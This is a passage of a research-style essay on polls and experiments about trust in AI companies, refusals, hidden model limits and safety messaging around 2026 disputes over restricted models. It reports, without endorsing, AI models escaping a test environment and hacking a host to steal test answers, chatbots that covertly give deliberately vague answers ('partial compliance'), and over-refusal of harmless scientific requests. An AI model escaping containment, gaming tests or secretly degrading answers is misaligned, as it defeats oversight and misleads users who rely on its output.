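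The 2007 survey suggests where resistance to the scheme would come from, because the scheme limits knowledge, although by certifying people. Supporters of open pathogen data also have a recent example. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, notes that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March, laboratories around the world were measuring how the virus binds to human cells and vaccine makers were using the data. The scheme might have put much of that work at level 3 or 4.

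The *Science* article would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. The post, though admiring of the scheme, objects that in January 2020 nobody knew how serious the outbreak was, and the panel might not yet have met. This is a strong objection to the mechanism, but not to the whole scheme. Governments could instead keep data on a newly discovered pathogen open until a panel decides otherwise. Approved scientists would also keep their access throughout, though approval takes time, and a new outbreak brings in laboratories that had no earlier reason to apply.

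The failed 2012 plan to share the bird flu methods only with vetted researchers supports both sides. Bloomfield and colleagues sensibly propose building the necessary system in advance, but the failure also shows how hard it is to limit sharing in this way, even for two papers.

The scheme has other weak points, some of which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. It deals mainly with new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already online. It also assumes that experimental measurements of how viruses behave are more dangerous as training data than plain genetic sequences. Several existing models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If that works in general, effective controls would have to cover ordinary viral genomes, which would affect far more scientists.

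### What the public wants from government and companies

On 18 and 19 June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline under the government's order, the polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults at its own expense. According to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), about 80 percent supported giving the federal government authority to block an AI system "found to pose a risk", and 89 percent wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment.

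The blocking question was worded as if an official had already found a risk, which was the point in dispute that month. Few people will object to acting on a risk that an official has found, but critics of the June order said that the officials had found very little. The question also had no option for people who were unsure, as its four answers ran from strong support to strong opposition.

Verasight also asked about the rules that AI companies propose for their own industry. Forty-three percent thought these were designed primarily to benefit the companies by favouring "established players" and blocking competition. David Sacks makes the same charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic. Nine percent thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, 15 percent saw both motives equally, and 33 percent were unsure.

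Large majorities support independent testing and a government power to block releases, both of which Anthropic has proposed, while few people trust the motives of companies that make such proposals. These views are compatible. Sacks treats suspicion of the companies as a reason to reject the rules they propose, but much of the public evidently does not.

Verasight then asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if "the model" was safe. The public dispute between the two prompted the question, according to *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Republicans preferred the government by 38 percent to 9.

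The most informative figure is the 56 percent of respondents who did not choose a side, even though the dispute dominated conversation among AI researchers. Only half had heard of Claude. Those who did choose a side preferred the government by about two to one, but that ratio does not measure trust in Anthropic, because respondents who trusted both or neither still had to pick one or say they didn't know enough.

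### Independent experts, and what happens when a poll leaves them out

YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the results on 12 June, the day of the government's order. Only 15 percent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution on the list. Twenty percent trusted the federal government to make these decisions, and 43 percent trusted independent experts.

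Anthropic paid for the survey, and the result is unflattering to companies like Anthropic, which makes it easier to believe. The result also helps Anthropic in one respect, because the company cites public demand for accountability alongside its own proposals for outside testing. Given these numbers, the two-to-one preference for the government in June looks less like confidence in officials, because Verasight offered people two of the less trusted choices and left out the one they like best.

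People who use AI every day both at work and at home, about 6 percent of the population, trusted AI companies more than others did. But they were about as likely as everyone else to want the government involved (74 percent, compared with 71 percent). Frequent use may increase trust in the companies, or people who already trusted them may have started using AI sooner. The survey cannot show which came first.

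The AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, just after Fable 5's release and before the order. In its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 62 percent preferred safety standards led by the government and 24 percent preferred ones led by companies. Asked to choose between a formal review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed" and light-touch oversight, 68 percent chose the review, so the drug comparison that Sacks mocked as an "FDA for AI" does not seem to put voters off.

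Support for federal oversight varied with wording, from 59 to 78 percent across the institute's eight ways of asking about it. The report says that its central questions included the counterargument, but the full wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the question with the highest support did not. It described safety rules as a way to stop people from creating bioweapons and AI from evading human control, but mentioned no benefit of "no regulation." The question with the lowest support included critics' view that testing could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow down American AI. A majority still supported testing. Majority support therefore held across all eight wordings, but its size depended a good deal on how the question was written.

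### Whether opinion is moving

Other organisations have repeated their questions, and Americans' answers to most of them have become more negative. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the university's March telephone poll of 1,397 adults. Seventy-four percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent in April 2025, and 76 percent said businesses were not transparent enough about their use of it, about the same as before. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent.

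A yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University measures trust in business more directly. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 percent of respondents trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30 to 20 percent. The question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or a supermarket, so it is a poor guide to how people feel about the few companies that build the models.

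The best-designed comparison comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed mostly the same people twice. The first round ran in February and March, before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and the second ran from mid-June to mid-July, starting days after the order against Fable 5. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The share who thought it had done too much stayed at 8 percent.

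Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent. The panel could evidently detect a change of opinion, so the spring's disputes over restricted models probably had little effect on what the public wanted from regulation. Most people already thought there was too little regulation.

### Doubts about prudence

The Annenberg centre's researchers have also studied what Americans think of scientists. For *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed national samples in February 2024 and February 2025, asking the same 13 questions about scientists in general and about scientists working on AI. They had asked these questions about climate scientists in 2023. Answers were scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable.

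AI scientists received the lowest ratings overall. They did worst on prudence, especially on whether their work causes unintended consequences, where they scored 2.33 in 2025 against 2.85 for scientists in general. Their scores barely changed during a year when many more people began using AI. Liberals and conservatives differed little in their opinions of AI scientists, but more in their opinions of climate scientists.

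According to Mayer and colleagues, trust rests on three judgements, and the individual answers can be compared with these. AI scientists scored 3.65 on competence, only about a quarter of a point below scientists in general. The gap was 0.59 on trustworthiness and 0.52 on sharing the respondent's values. The public therefore doubts the character and aims of people who work on AI much more than their skill. A developer that answers every complaint by improving its filter is addressing competence, which the public already doubts least.

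The finding also gives some support to the safety framing. If people worry mainly that AI scientists will cause unintended consequences, a company that holds back a dangerous model is doing what a prudent scientist should. But Walter and colleagues asked about scientists, many of whom work at universities, and not about companies or restrictions.

### What the polls cannot show

These polls were about who should regulate AI. None covered models refusing to answer questions, companies vetting users, or findings being withheld. People who want the government to be able to stop a dangerous product may or may not approve of a company blocking a virologist, and the polls don't show whether they would call it censorship.

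The polls also left out the central trade-off in the dispute, between preventing misuse and avoiding delays to research. In the Verasight poll, 87 percent were at least somewhat concerned about AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, while 61 percent were excited about its benefits for scientific research, more than for any other area on the list. In Anthropic's survey, the most common hope for AI was curing diseases such as cancer, which 48 percent put among their top three. Nobody seems to have asked, for example, whether a company should block advanced questions about viruses from everybody it has not vetted if this slowed some vaccine research by a few months, so both sides can claim public support.

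### Trust before and after a dispute

No published survey appears to have measured scientists' or the public's trust in a named AI developer before and after a dispute over a restriction. Companies may track their own reputations without publishing the results.

None of these surveys shows how opinion of a particular developer changed over the events of 2026. The machine-learning researchers rated OpenAI by name, but only once. Verasight asked about Anthropic by name, but only during the dispute and only in comparison with the government. The Annenberg panel covers the relevant months but has no question about any developer. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey, which would allow a comparison before and after those events. But it asks about AI companies in general, and it could not separate the effect of Anthropic's hidden limit from that of, say, layoffs that people blame on AI.

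Ordinary national polls also include too few of the people who matter here. Of the respondents Verasight asked, 9 percent, or about 146 people, had used Claude in the past month. A sample that size has a margin of error of at least eight points, and two such polls would have to differ by about 11 points before anyone could be confident that trust had changed. Such a sample would include almost no biologists.

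To answer the question, a survey would have to go to the same few hundred biologists, security researchers and machine-learning researchers every few months, and ask separately about each developer's competence, goodwill and honesty. It would also need a comparison company. Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of biologists who trusted Anthropic fell from 40 to 30 percent after a dispute, while trust in a developer that had changed nothing fell from 40 to 35. Only about five of the ten points would then be due to the dispute, and the rest would be part of the general cooling towards AI that Gallup and Quinnipiac have recorded. Scientific societies already have the membership lists for such a survey, and AAAS used its own in 2007.

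## Experiments on refusals, framing and trust

Polls show that few Americans trust AI companies, but not what would change their minds. Experiments can help because researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot or a text. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the version they saw is the likely cause. Most experiments on this subject measured reactions to one reply or a short description, rather than trust in a named developer after a dispute.

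### The form of a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant asked a chatbot eight everyday questions, four while playing someone with an innocent motive and four while playing someone with a bad one. For example, a participant asking how to gather somebody's family history played either a genealogist working for a client or a blackmailer.

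A language model had written the replies in advance, and half of them answered the question in full. The rest held back in one of four ways. A flat refusal declined in a few words, an explained refusal added the reason, and a redirection declined but offered help with something related. In what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, the reply looked cooperative but was deliberately vague, and gave no sign that anything was missing. Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7, with these average results:

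| Reply | Satisfying | Would use again | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.28 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.24 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

The form of the reply explained 22 percent of the variation in how appropriate people found it, and the user's motive explained almost none. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent.

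That comparison is misleading, because two opposite effects cancel out. In the paper's regression, participants playing malicious users rated a flat refusal about one point more appropriate than those playing innocent users, but rated a full answer about 0.3 points less appropriate. Getting a flat refusal instead of a full answer lowered the rating by about 3 points for innocent users and 1.7 for malicious ones. Motive mattered a good deal when the chatbot refused outright, and the innocent users, who were in the position of the blocked biologists, minded most. Part of the gap may come from the design, since the participants whose innocent questions the chatbot refused also saw it answer the malicious ones in full.

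The researchers also tested reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. The reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four kinds of refusal, which may help explain why the nine language models in the study seldom used it.

### How often a model refuses

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 American Prolific users to judge 18 replies to general-knowledge questions. One group saw a system that never refused. The other groups saw systems that refused two or four of the questions, with or without a reason. When given, the reason was that the system had found either too little information or conflicting information. Half of the answers each system gave were false.

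When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When refusals were frequent, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

Nahar and colleagues found no significant difference among five groups in people's overall opinion of the system, whether or not it refused. They measured this opinion by combining 13 ratings, including how trustworthy and reliable the system seemed. This combined rating is the closest either experiment came to measuring trust, and the result suggests that people can dislike a refusal without thinking worse of the system. But the session took about 17 minutes, and even the system that never refused was wrong half the time, so people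 had little trust in any of the systems for refusals to reduce. People with a strong dislike of uncertainty did rate the system that never refused higher, by 0.41 points.

Participants rated the answers of refusing systems as no more accurate than those of the system that always replied, so there was no sign of the extra credibility a developer might hope to gain from a cautious model.

The higher refusal rate in the experiment was 22 percent, but several leading models refused far more of the harmless protein-design requests in RefusalBench. An explanatory notice may therefore satisfy someone who rarely sees one, but is unlikely to do much for a protein engineer. The reasons given in the experiment also concerned the system's lack of knowledge, not safety, and Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work by Pasch in which users gave substantially lower ratings to refusals on ethical grounds.

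### Hidden limits, visible fallbacks and flat refusals

Flat refusals did worst on every measure in the table. A developer that has to refuse should at least give the reason, since doing so has little downside unless the reason would help an attacker.

Neither experiment tested a visible fallback like the one Anthropic uses for Fable 5. Redirection is the nearest equivalent, but it offers help with a different subject, whereas a fallback passes the user's question to a weaker model. Users' reactions would probably depend on whether that model answers or also declines.

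The results for partial compliance could tempt a developer to hide a model's limits. Partial compliance scored 1.27 points higher than an explained refusal on satisfaction and slightly higher on transparency, although it was the only one of the four response types in which the model concealed what it was doing. Participants did not learn of the deception during the experiment, so they could not lower their ratings because of it.

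Suppose that hiding a limit gains a developer goodwill worth *g*, that users who discover it withdraw goodwill worth *L*, and that the chance of discovery is *q*. Hiding the limit then helps the developer's reputation only if

*g* > *q* × *L*

Zheng and colleagues measured something close to *g*, but not *L*. For Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research, *q* was close to 1 because Anthropic itself had disclosed the policy. The reaction suggests *L* was large among AI researchers. The formula also leaves out the harm to a user who relies on a spoiled answer.

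### Trust in AI advances and in AI companies

People may trust a technology less because it uses AI, whatever limits its developer sets. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel three short texts about advances in language, medicine and dating in March and April 2024. Half read about AI advances, such as a program that detects cervical cancer in images, and the others read about scientific advances without AI, such as an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer. Everyone then rated their trust in each advance.

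People trusted the AI advances less in all three fields. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating. A standard deviation measures how far answers typically fall from their average, and researchers often call a gap of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In medicine, men trusted the two kinds of advance about equally, and nearly all the gap came from women.

The texts differed in more than the presence of AI. The language group compared the models behind ChatGPT with a finding about how babies learn speech, and the dating group compared a chatbot companion with research on brain chemistry. People may trust a finding because they believe it is true, but trusting a product means being willing to rely on it. The medical texts are the fairest comparison because both described something meant for patients, and they produced the smallest gap.

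Nikolova and Angrisani also estimated what explained the gap. In medicine, a lack of excitement accounted for about half of the explained part, and fear for only 8 percent. If that holds more widely, public trust in medical AI depends more on hope of benefit than on fear, and stories about delayed treatments may hurt a developer more than its warnings help it. This is a guess, because participants reported their feelings and their trust at the same time, so it is hard to tell which influenced the other, and because they rated their trust in an advance, not in the company that made it.

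Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) studied trust in imaginary companies in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*. In February 2024 they recruited 600 people in Singapore through Telegram groups. Each participant graded 40 company descriptions, and the researchers analysed the last 27. The descriptions varied five features, each with a good, a middling and a poor version. The features came from a framework that builds on work by Mayer and colleagues on ability, integrity and benevolence.

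| Feature, in its best version | Gain in grade over the worst version |
|---|---|
| Transparency: explains fully how its technology works | 1.82 |
| Benevolence: envisions benefits to society and uses customers' feedback | 1.52 |
| Standards: follows international industry rules, not only its own | 0.62 |
| Reliability: the technology copes with many complex situations | 0.14 |
| Data: trains on a small amount of data designed for the task | 0.02 |

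A company that gave selective explanations gained 0.87, nearly half as much as one that explained everything. This is mildly encouraging for developers that cannot fully describe a safety filter without helping people get past it. In another part of the experiment, participants chose between two companies that each had one fault. They were most forgiving of technology that worked only in standard situations and least forgiving of a company that explained nothing.

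These results support the suspicion that better technology does little to repair trust when people doubt a company's motives. But explaining how a technology works is different from disclosing what it will refuse to do, and none of the descriptions mentioned a restriction or a danger. The descriptions could also simply state that an imaginary company explains everything, while real explanations can be very long, like the system card in which Anthropic disclosed its hidden limit.

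### Messages about danger

Developers defend restrictions by warning of catastrophe, and the evidence on how such warnings persuade people is mostly weaker than the evidence on refusals. On four days in July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions to scripts about AI risk. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a client or give the number of participants. Its stated takeaway is a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so the exercise was closer to campaign research than a neutral test.

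In the first round, the script argued that people should fear future catastrophes because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, news spread that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack on their own.

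Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story for the second round and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed like fearmongering now seemed plausible to them.

This fits the marketing reading. An incident that embarrasses the company is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch than a warning from its chief executive, although it also advertises how capable the models are. But in the second script, Engagious also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. It did not randomly assign participants to hear one script or the other in the same week, so the incident's effect cannot be separated from the other differences. Engagious also tested an optimistic script and judged its arguments weak, but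 a firm looking for a persuasive case for guardrails had little reason to write the best possible case against them.

Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. If these results are typical, a developer may be able to win support for a narrow limit without frightening people.

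A larger and better-designed British trial also casts doubt on the effectiveness of the most extreme warnings. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Human extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) offers three psychological reasons for such a result: people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no link to their own lives. However, someone can believe that a danger is real, and that a company is right to guard against it, without wanting to campaign about it.

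Sweeping optimism about AI does not have wide appeal either. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* asked American voters about the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that AI, "far from a risk that we should fear", is something people have a moral duty to develop. Thirty-two percent agreed and 31 percent disagreed. The survey measured reactions to quotations, so it cannot show whether the statement changed anyone's mind.

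### Why online panels may mislead about scientists

In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, only 2.7 percent of participants, about 16 people, had a doctorate. More than a third used AI tools daily or almost daily, so the sample was not typical of the public either.

The bigger difference is that a virologist with a grant deadline loses work when a chatbot refuses. Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues were only pretending to want the information, and Prolific paid them whether or not the chatbot answered. The researchers could not confirm that everyone stayed in character.

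Scientists would also judge the answers differently. The researchers' example of partial compliance was a reply stating that such processes usually involve several chemical reactions at varying temperatures. A layperson might find this helpful, but a chemist would notice that it contains no usable information. The good ratings for vague answers therefore probably depend on users who cannot tell what is missing.

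Scientists might be more forgiving in other ways. Many already work under biosafety rules, and some virologists interviewed in 2024 accepted monitoring of dangerous work, so a specific, well-argued reason could satisfy them more than it satisfies the public. But they are also better at spotting a bad reason, and only an experiment with scientists could show which effect is stronger.

### Testing one restriction under two descriptions

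None of these experiments described the same restriction as safety to one group and as censorship to another. A researcher could do this with a real case, such as that of the virologist in Taiwan. Every participant would read the same core facts about the question, the notice and the rules for trusted access. One group would read nothing more. Another would also read that the filter is a safeguard against people who want to make viruses more dangerous, and a third that it censors legitimate science and delays treatments. A fourth would read both accounts, as people who follow these disputes usually do.

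The researcher should also test versions that change only the label, from "safeguard" to "censorship". If the label alone had little effect, showing people what a filter had blocked would persuade them more than calling it censorship.

Participants would rate the developer's ability, goodwill and integrity separately. They should also make a choice with consequences, such as which of two companies' models to use for a paid task. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

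*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The other numbers give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. For a *d* of 0.2, each group needs 392 people, or about 1,570 in all. That is easy with an online panel and difficult with virologists. With 200 biologists in each of two groups, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would be about 0.28.

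Studying hidden limits would take a longer experiment, in which scientists use a model for their own work over several weeks. Participants would agree in advance that the researchers might alter the model. On harmless tasks, some would then get visible fallbacks and others silently weakened answers. The researchers would tell half of the second group that their answers had been weakened, measure everyone's trust, and then tell the other half. The difference in trust between the two halves would be the first direct estimate of *L*, and another survey a few months later would show how much of the lost trust had returned.
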